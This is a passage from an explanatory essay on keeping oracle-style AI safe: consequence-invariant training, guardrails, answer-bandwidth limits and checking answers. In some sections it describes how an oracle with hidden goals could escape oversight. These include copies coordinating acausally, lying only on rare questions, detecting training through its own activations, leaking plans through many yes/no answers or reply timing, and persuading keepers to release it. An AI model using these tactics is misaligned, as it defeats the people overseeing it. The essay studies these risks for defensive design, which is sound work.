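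The last distinction concerns decision theory, or how a system evaluates its options. A *causal* oracle considers only what its own answer will cause. An *acausal* one also treats its choice as evidence of what similar systems will choose. Suppose 100 copies of an oracle each answer one question, and each can nudge the ministry toward a more predictable policy. A nudge lowers the score of the copy that makes it by 0.01 points and raises the score of each other copy by 0.001. A short-sighted causal oracle won't nudge, because that would only lower its own score. An acausal one may calculate that if it nudges, the other 99 probably will too, so it expects to gain 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089 points. The copies could steer the ministry together without exchanging a message, even though each aims only to score well on its own question.

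An oracle that ignores both kinds of influence would be the safest, but Rubi and Johannes think one is unlikely to arise by default. They think short-sightedness, however, is more likely than not under the kind of training they discuss. When a commenter asked why they didn't just assume short-sightedness, they replied that nothing in the training pushes toward it and that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter warned that training on human feedback can make a model less short-sighted.

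They also give a reason to expect honest forecasts. An oracle that maximizes its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to announce, while an honest one can stop after the first step. The second step never improves the score in training, where announcements have no effect, so a training method that favors simpler solutions might never produce it. This is plausible for a system that learns only from historical data, but much less so for one that developers later reward for how its published forecasts turn out. Bengio and colleagues want to rule out such rewards through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a model for what its deployed answers cause.

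## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its answers bring about?

Consequence-invariant training is the core of the Scientist AI, the most developed current proposal for an oracle without goals. The proposal comes from LawZero, founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It would help human scientists, check the actions AI agents propose, and help researchers build even more capable systems safely.

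Earlier writers on oracles mostly asked how to confine a powerful system that might already have goals. LawZero wants to train the system so that goals don't form. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a mixture of the actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two and let intelligence grow. Four months later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that training a system this way is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

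### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so it also learns to imitate those purposes. LawZero would first turn the text into records of who said what, a process it calls contextualization. If a company writes in a press release, "Our vaccine stops transmission," the record reads "The company said in March that its vaccine stops transmission." That record is true even if the vaccine does not stop transmission. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

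The predictor then has to use the evidence to answer a separate question, whether the vaccine really stops transmission. Suppose the chance was 30% before the press release, and the company would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The press release raises the chance to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or about 40%. A thousand websites that copy the release don't change this figure if they would have copied it whether or not the claim was true. But an ordinary language model trained on those thousand pages would become more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat.

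The predictor might still learn only who says what. To prevent this, the design requires it to consider whether a claim is true each time it learns from a record of someone making it. Bengio and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that facts will turn out to be the better explanations, because a single fact about a vaccine, for example, can account for trial reports, doctors' complaints and news stories in many languages.

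The difficulty is again latent knowledge. Inside the network, "the vaccine stops transmission" might come to mean "well-informed people would conclude that it does," as in a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement with the wrong meaning would conflict with measurements and with other statements that use the same words. They suggest testing the predictor with paraphrases, translations and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they report a fact or a claim. Such tests should catch crude failures, but not mistakes that all the testers share. Bengio and colleagues concede that their approach only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, since a network may have beliefs that it can't express as statements.

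The paper also lacks a finished method for contextualization and gives only the requirements that one must meet. A program would have to go through an enormous amount of text and decide, for example, whether a table in a medical journal is a measurement or a scientist's claim to have measured something. When in doubt, it should record a claim, which is cautious but leaves few plain facts outside mathematics and the sciences for the predictor to learn from.

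### A predictor and an explainer

The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. For harder questions, a second trained component, the explainer, proposes intermediate claims for the predictor to score. Suppose someone asks whether an outbreak will reach the capital, and the explainer proposes the claim "The disease spreads through water." The predictor gives the claim a 70% chance. It puts the chance of the outbreak reaching the capital at 90% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, and people can see the claim and the probabilities used to calculate it.

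The explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an untrusted prover in theoretical computer science, whose arguments a limited but reliable verifier checks. If the explainer offers a self-serving argument, the predictor should give its steps low probabilities. If the predictor were perfectly consistent, the explainer couldn't change the answer, because the laws of probability would make the weighted average 69% whichever claim it proposed. A real network will be somewhat inconsistent, so the choice of claims can push its answer up or down. The explainer can also omit a consideration, and scoring the claims it does propose won't reveal the omission.

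### Withholding dangerous answers

An honest predictor would also answer a poisoner honestly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before that number is released, a guardrail in the scaffold checks how likely a designated harm is if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. In the example, releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing the harm, so the system replies that it has no prediction to give.

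In the formal version, the guardrail compares log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while raising it from 40% to 41% adds only 0.04. The guardrail therefore allows much larger percentage-point increases in risk when the situation is already dangerous, which a health ministry may not want.

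The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. During an epidemic, withholding a forecast can lead to deaths, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of disaster and the effects accumulated, a 1% chance would rise to 60%, even though the guardrail might have allowed each answer.

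### When the right theory is in the minority

A guardrail can calculate the posterior correctly and still underestimate a danger, because the posterior averages over theories and may give the correct one little weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If all the members are equally credible, the only way to be sure of not underestimating the risk is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. If some are more credible than others, the guardrail can take that into account.

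Here is an invented example with three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 7.3%. One cautious rule is to use the estimate from the theory with the largest product, which is B's 60%. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true risk is no higher than this rule's estimate. The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and it doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

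A more general rule works even if the observations depend on one another. The guardrail considers theories from the most to the least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own. Its risk estimate is the highest risk under any theory it kept. With α at 5%, it keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 60%, while lowering α to 0.5% adds C and raises the estimate to 100%.

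If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low. Meeting this condition can make the guardrail extremely cautious. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the ministry wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20 million. Far-fetched theories would then stay on the list, and any of them could block an action by predicting disaster.

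The 2024 paper tested these rules in a small game with ten actions, where the player learned about the rewards by playing. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions but earned little reward, because it blocked almost everything. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory failed often when it accepted a 10% risk on each move, because 25 such moves have a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

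The game had at most 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to weigh them all. For the real world, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and search for the cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues list both tasks as open problems.

They also show how caution might protect against tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts infections and another predicts recorded infections. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can favor one theory over the other, so a guardrail with a small enough α almost certainly keeps both. If tampering is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block a plan to end the testing program even though its data contain no example of anyone trying this.

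### What the training forbids

All of this assumes that the predictor doesn't distort its estimates to bring about some outcome. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that it never gains anything by doing so.

| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Penalizing the predictor for a poor estimate about an outbreak in its fixed dataset | Yes |
| Asking it what would happen if the ministry published a forecast of 40% | Yes |
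| Rewarding answers that users like | No |
| Keeping whichever version's published forecasts came true most often | No |
| Adding the results of a published forecast to the data for a later training run | Yes, as an ordinary record |

The predictor can estimate the effects of its own answers when someone asks, so it isn't consequence-blind, but those effects never count for or against it in training. The ban on choosing versions by their record in use may be the hardest to keep, because customers choose between forecasters by their records. The last row also lets some influence back in, because a later model will learn from a world that an earlier one helped to shape. The data must show which forecasts people had read, or the later model can't separate the forecasts' effects from other causes.

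Bengio and colleagues express the requirement mathematically as a symmetry. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is correct once published, so a predictor with a goal could choose forecasts that steer the counter toward it. Swapping left and right leaves the setup unchanged, so a predictor with no stake in the outcome must treat the two directions alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must forecast a 25% chance of a step to the right at position −3.

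Such a predictor can't drive the counter to 5 from every starting position, because it would have to push right at both 3 and −3. It could still, as the paper acknowledges, drive the counter to zero by pushing left at 3 and right at −3, which is symmetric. The protection also depends, as the paper notes, on how many such symmetries the world has, and few of the harms that worry people have an obvious mirror image.

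The paper proves that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but a half-trained network won't, because its errors will be lopsided. The paper therefore requires the symmetry only of the training process, which must not favor one of two predictors merely because of the future that predictor would bring about. Training that meets this requirement can still produce a predictor whose errors happen to push events in a harmful direction. The paper's main theorem concerns how often this happens.

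### Choosing between forecasts that would all come true

Training of this kind doesn't determine which forecast to publish when there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be correct once announced. In the example of the newspaper forecasting a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The predictor estimates the chance of a run for each number the newspaper might print, and the scaffold chooses among the fixed points.

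Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that the system could pick the least definite forecast. For the bank that is presumably 60%, which is closest to even odds. By July, Bengio and colleagues wanted the scaffold to follow explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If a bank run counts as the harm, the scaffold would pick 10%. If no forecast would stay correct once published, the scaffold can publish one with the smallest possible error.

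The July rule uses the forecast to steer events, but people set the goal and can read it. Hardly anyone would object to this in the bank's case. It is harder to accept when the forecast determines which of two rival companies survives, because whoever defines "harm" is then favoring one company over the other.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than an agreed limit, compared with withholding every answer. The guardrail uses the predictor's own risk estimates, so a predictor can be dangerous only if its estimates of the risk from its answers are wrong.

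The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random settings, before any training. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply that share by within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

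Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one in a billion of the random networks in any band is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless.

The proof is short. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same upper bound. Showing that the product is small is harder, and the paper argues for this but doesn't prove it.

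| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is indifferent between futures that the prior treats alike | Proved |
| The bound holds if *C*_bad is finite and training can't reach predictors that were impossible at the start | Proved |
| If the predictor approaches the posterior, it will rarely be nearly certain when the posterior isn't | Proved |
| The predictor does approach the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
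| Statements written as facts mean what they appear to mean | Assumed |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them by accident | Argued informally |

### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. In one example, the predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users. It would have to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

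The tiny number holds only if errors are independent, but neural networks tend to make related errors together. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned the false rule that flattering messages are harmless. That single rule could produce all 10,000 errors, so about one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous. According to an appendix to the paper, the estimate of rarity can be badly wrong if networks with the same loss easily vary in the directions that produce the harmful errors. Counting the possible combinations of errors therefore can't establish how rare dangerous predictors are, because that depends on how networks generalize.

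Sampling won't easily settle whether dangerous predictors are rare, either. *R*_shell describes random networks, but a random network almost never predicts well enough to land in the low-loss bands where trained networks end up. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to explore those bands, so that researchers could search them for dangerous predictors. Finding many would disprove the claim that they are rare, though the paper admits the claim could still be false if the search found none.

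### Could goals form anyway?

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep *C*_bad small. If no reward depends on what an answer causes, training does not directly favor a dangerous predictor over a harmless one with the same loss, but it could still favor one by accident. For example, a network might predict better if it plans which facts to work out next, and that planning might come to serve some other goal as well. Such a network might answer nearly every question accurately and lie only when a lie served that goal.

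Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. They add that a hidden goal would have to appear among the explainer's claims or else produce a pattern of errors, which would raise the loss. They also require the training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that neglecting those questions would noticeably raise the loss.

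These replies are good against a system that has to lie often, but weaker against one that lies on one question in a million, because its average loss would hardly change. The argument for rarity covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it would not cover a harm that took only a few moderate lies. One false "no" when asked whether a genetic sequence is dangerous might be enough. The paper's fallback is that with unlimited computing power the predictor would reach the exact posterior, and any hidden goal would disappear along with the errors, but real training stops before that point.

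### What the argument leaves out

Even if both factors are small, the bound covers only harm from the predictor's own misalignment. It supports the ministry's assumption that the oracle doesn't choose answers for their consequences, but gives less support to the other four assumptions. Bengio and colleagues exclude from the bound honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a slight underestimate of how fast a disease spreads.

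Gaps in the data cause a subtler problem, because the theorem measures safety against the posterior's predictions rather than what really happens. If a vaccine is dangerous in pregnancy but nothing in the data suggests it, the posterior will miss the danger, and a predictor that also misses it will count as safe. Someone could also choose the data or the prior to push the posterior toward a harmful answer. The authors think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they leave it outside the analysis.

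They also exclude deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, and the safety of agents that people build by putting the predictor in a scaffold. The guarantee covers only a single predictor. Two counterfactual oracles could bring back a fixed point that each was designed to avoid, and nobody has shown that several Scientist AIs would avoid similar effects. The theorem also doesn't provide a full solution to the problem of latent knowledge, though it doesn't require one.

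### Would it be accurate enough to compete?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, states that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety." This is true of the target, since the posterior is both the honest answer and the best estimate from the data, but it is doubtful in practice. Developers lose useful information when they can't choose between versions by how they performed in use, and the guardrail withholds some accurate answers. The full design also rules out starting from an existing language model, although the paper suggests doing so in experiments.

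Bengio and colleagues answer that contextualization only adds information to the text, so a good enough predictor could still reconstruct everything an ordinary language model predicts. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they have not tested.

Critics also object that an oracle which ignores its own influence will be wrong about a world where people act on its answers. The objection applies to the counterfactual oracle, but much less to the current Scientist AI, which can estimate what would happen if it gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues call learning to estimate this well an open problem, and the July paper suggests training the predictor on small, artificial cases of self-fulfilling forecasts.

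In a podcast interview recorded in April 2026, Robert Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that the Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current models, because the leading companies would then be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. These reasons may explain why the companies have held back, but they aren't evidence that the new method would work better. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio didn't guarantee that the work would be finished in time, but he argued that with so much at stake, it would be foolish to rely only on patching current systems.

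Customers also want agents, so in the short term Bengio proposes using the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, since judging whether an action is harmful requires only a prediction. But an agent may be more capable than the predictor that checks it, and it can keep trying. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. An agent that has learned where the guardrail is weak would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues had already listed this among the problems to solve in 2024.

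Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero eventually hopes to build an agent by adding a scaffold that queries the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the July theorem doesn't extend to it.

### Tests so far

The July paper contains no experiments and leaves most of the testing to future work. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was building the system step by step and evaluating each component at increasing scales.

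In an experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the activations of ordinary language models while the models read a particular sentence, either by switching some activations off or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have switched activations off during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell from its own activations whether it is being trained. A predictor with a hidden goal could use such a signal to answer honestly during training, when errors are penalized, and lie when the ministry uses it.

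## Do limits on questions and answers make an oracle safe?

If the ministry can't be sure that training kept its oracle free of hidden goals, it can still limit the oracle's answers. An oracle that can only reply "yes" or "no" can't flatter the minister or write a plan. Such limits work whatever goals the oracle has, so they are a useful second defense. But they also make the oracle less useful, and people can undo them by asking more questions.

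All of these limits assume that physical confinement works, so that the answers are the machine's only way to affect the world.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle that picks each answer from a list people have drawn up in advance. Even if the oracle wants to persuade a reader to free it, which is their worst-case assumption, it can't do so if no message on the list would be persuasive enough. People can write the list by hand, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow every message shorter than that. Nobody knows that length, so a careful designer would choose a low estimate.

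Suppose the ministry lists 32 districts and asks which will record the most new cases next month. At the end of the month, the oracle gets a reward of 1 if the district it named came first, 0 if it came last, and something in between otherwise. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one gets its reward after people have read and reacted to its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving," meaning that announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

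Suppose districts A, B and C would record 900, 800 and 750 cases if the oracle made no announcement. The ministry sends extra testers to whichever district the oracle names, and they find cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. If they find 50, A will record the most cases whichever district the oracle names, because naming B would raise its count only to 850. If they find 200, naming B would raise its count to 1,000 and naming C would raise its count to 950, so any of the three answers would prove correct, and the oracle's answer would determine which district records the most cases.

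The design can also handle some questions of judgment. If the ministry wants to know which of 32 research projects is most promising, it can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out. The ministry can judge this itself, although that again rewards the oracle for impressing its evaluators.

Preventing an oracle from persuading people to release it is only part of making it safe. Even a one-word answer can do harm, since a wrong "yes" to "Is this vaccine safe in pregnancy?" could kill many people. Whether a list of allowed answers is safe therefore depends on the question and on what people will do with each answer.

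### How small answers add up

A bit is one choice between two options, so five bits allow 2⁵ = 32 different messages. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. That gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, and checking each of the 32 messages on its own doesn't show that every pair is safe. For example, "close" and "hospitals" could each be harmless as single words but form a harmful instruction together.

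The method is safe if people can settle each oracle's reward before they consult the next. Suppose one of 1,024 wells is contaminated. The first oracle names a group of 32 wells, a laboratory tests a mixed sample from that group, and the oracle gets its reward and shuts down. A second oracle then picks a well within the group. Neither oracle can gain by cooperating with the other.

If two oracles each give half an answer, and neither half means anything without the other, both wait for their rewards until somebody has read the whole message. Both would then gain if the message persuaded the reader to release them. A single oracle has the same incentive if its reward depends on a series of answers, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on a separate reward for each question.

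Even with separate rewards, people can assemble a long answer from many short ones. A genetic sequence of 50 letters, with four possibilities for each, takes 100 yes-or-no questions. For a written plan, someone could ask, "The best plan for ending the epidemic begins with the following letters. Is the next character in the first half of the alphabet?" If the alphabet has 32 characters, including punctuation marks, five such questions determine each one. A plan of 2,000 characters takes 10,000 questions, which a program asking ten per second would finish in about 17 minutes. Although the oracle only answered yes or no, the ministry now has a long plan that the oracle wrote and that nobody there may fully understand.

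A limit on the information in each answer therefore has to come with a limit on the total. For example, the ministry wanted 300 probabilities to compare 20 policies. A probability with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, or almost 10 bits, so 300 of them carry nearly 3,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of text. Rounding each to the nearest 10% cuts the total to about 1,040 bits, but the ministry could no longer tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that richer answers may be worth some extra risk because people then need fewer follow-up questions.

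The count of possible messages also has to include everything else the oracle can vary, such as when it replies. If it can answer "yes" or "no" in any of 60 different seconds, it can send 120 different messages instead of two. Releasing every reply at a fixed time stops the oracle from sending information through its timing.

### Resets, narrow subjects and short conversations

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered resetting the oracle after each answer, keeping it to a narrow subject and avoiding long conversations without a clear purpose.

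A reset erases the oracle's memory, so it can't carry a scheme from one question to the next or learn which arguments work on a particular official. But the people asking the questions still remember earlier answers, and if they paste one into a new question, the oracle can read any message it left there for itself. It can also infer a good deal from the question alone. If it is asked where to store ten million doses, it can tell that the ministry accepted the vaccine. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks limits on what an oracle is told below resets because people can't know how much a superintelligence would infer from a few sentences.

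A narrow subject helps most when it limits what the system knows. An oracle trained only on the physics of proteins would know little about ministers and how to persuade them. If the ministry restricts only the questions, a system that knows everything will still draw on all of its knowledge for each answer. Many useful subjects can't be kept narrow. Forecasting an epidemic, for example, means predicting whether people will stay at home and believe the government. Even an oracle that knows only about proteins could return a sequence that causes terrible harm.

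The ban on aimless conversation is meant to deny the oracle time to find a person's weak points. Yudkowsky provided early evidence for this worry by playing a boxed AI in text conversations. Each opponent was offered $10 for keeping him in, and he talked his way out in three of the five games. Five games between people are weak evidence about machines, but much larger experiments now exist.

### How far AI answers can move people

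*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. The most persuasive humans were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

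The most useful result for oracle design comes from an experiment that limited the length and speed of an AI's replies. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When it was limited to about 55 words and delayed by about 92 seconds, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

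Shorter, slower answers should therefore make an oracle less persuasive, but the slowed-down AI still moved people by roughly 10 points, about as much as the coached debaters did. A few dozen words per message also leave far more room for argument than a list of 32 answers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A ministry that can postpone a decision might benefit from letting the effect fade, but decisions in an epidemic can rarely wait months.

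These systems had instructions to persuade, and their partners were taking part in a study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found in survey experiments that leading models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Neither result shows how much a chatbot could change people's minds in everyday use without their noticing.

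Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, although a finer scale showed a small effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

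The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. It also wrote less about basic income, typically 54 words in a conversation compared with 212 in the open one. But the lack of openings can't be the whole explanation, because people whose usual conversations offered more of them heard the arguments more than twice as often and were no more persuaded.

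This is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into conversations about something else, but less so for the ministry, which asks its oracle about the decision the oracle might try to influence. On this evidence, the ministry has more to fear from long answers full of claims about that decision than from idle conversation. However, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A system that was trained to persuade, or was far more capable, might influence people more through idle conversation.

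### What to ask

The 2012 advice was to ask for predictions before asking for plans, and to prefer specific questions with answers people can check and consequences they can reverse.

Asking an oracle for a plan gives it far more room to influence events. If the ministry's staff write 32 plans and ask which would prevent the most deaths, the oracle's answer contains only five bits of information, and every step comes from people who understand the plans. If the oracle writes the plan, it makes thousands of small choices, any of which might serve some other purpose. But by considering only its staff's plans, the ministry misses the best plan when they would never have thought of it, and finding such plans is a large part of the reason for building an oracle. The ministry could start with predictions and ask for plans only after the oracle has earned some trust, though a good record of predictions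 is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if the oracle helped to make them come true.

Specific questions leave less to interpretation, and questions whose answers the ministry can check let it catch mistakes. If the decisions based on the answers can be reversed, mistakes that nobody catches do less damage. A ministry that follows all this advice will mostly ask modest questions, such as which of two districts should get the next mobile clinic.

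### When the right answer is the danger

These precautions mostly target wrong or manipulative answers, but a correct answer can also do harm. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found, in tests of its unreleased models, existing mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

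A question about such a weakness can follow most of the 2012 advice, because it is specific and an expert can check the answer by trying the attack. But people can't unlearn a method of attack once it has spread, and replacing cryptography takes time. Both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers gives little protection here. The question "Does this algorithm have a weakness that an ordinary computer could exploit?" takes one bit to answer, but an attacker who sees a "yes" learns that a search is worth the expense. The attacker could then work out the method by asking more yes-or-no questions. Safety depends on who asks the questions and who sees the replies. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because two companies found weaknesses independently and others may too. Anthropic and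 OpenAI warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

Keeping every result secret would also be a mistake, because defenders need to know what to repair. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Whoever runs an oracle has to decide whether to keep each answer secret, sometimes before the people who could help them decide are allowed to see it.

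Both companies are also strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards limit subject matter to protect others from the person asking.

### What computability theory rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is impossible in general to prove an oracle harmless, which its owners might hope to do instead of restricting it.

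No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes. Somebody could write a program that carries out the calculation and then does something harmful, and the checker would classify that program as harmful exactly when the calculation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every calculation, whether it finishes. If one could, somebody could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite, much as the ministry's reaction to the hospital forecast made every forecast wrong.

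The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a proof about one particular program may still be possible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research center on existential risk, makes this point with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

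Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can test every possible model for alignment, and conclude that designers should build guarantees into a system from the start, including a guarantee that it always stops.

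One example in the 2021 paper was a set of very simple imaginary computers with only five internal states. Some of these stop and others run forever, and about 40 were still unsettled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled them all with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 machines. The longest-running machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The proof shows that it can be possible to determine whether each program in a restricted class stops, even though no method can do this for all programs. But these programs are tiny, and the four-state machines had been settled more than 40 years earlier.

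Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted systems would be useful enough, since problems such as epidemics require a machine that takes in information about the state of the world. But the ministry can restrict a machine's output without understanding how the machine works. A small separate program could stop the oracle after an hour, pass on its reply if it is one of the 32 permitted answers, and otherwise print "undetermined." If the confinement holds, the ministry can receive only those 33 messages, whatever program is running inside. Engineers could quickly prove this about the small program, but they couldn't prove that the messages are harmless, because that depends on what the minister asked and what she does after reading the reply.

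## How can people check an answer they could not have found themselves?

Even if an oracle's messages are limited, the ministry still has to check whether an answer is true when it could not have found that answer itself. But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

Finding two smaller numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, stopping at 83 (83 × 97 = 8,051). Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The difference in work between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. For the product of two 300-digit primes, trying every possible divisor could take about 10³⁰⁰ steps, and even the best publicly known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long, but a laptop can multiply the two primes in well under a second.

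Anyone can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, even if a hostile oracle supplied them. But if the oracle replies that it couldn't find any factors, people have nothing to multiply and can't tell whether it tried. The difference in difficulty between finding factors and checking them may also be smaller than it looks, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects AI to discover algorithms that will break some of the cryptosystems now in use.

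### What can settle a question

| Question for the oracle | What can settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a route that takes a van to all 40 clinics in under eight hours." | A calculation | The driving times may be wrong |
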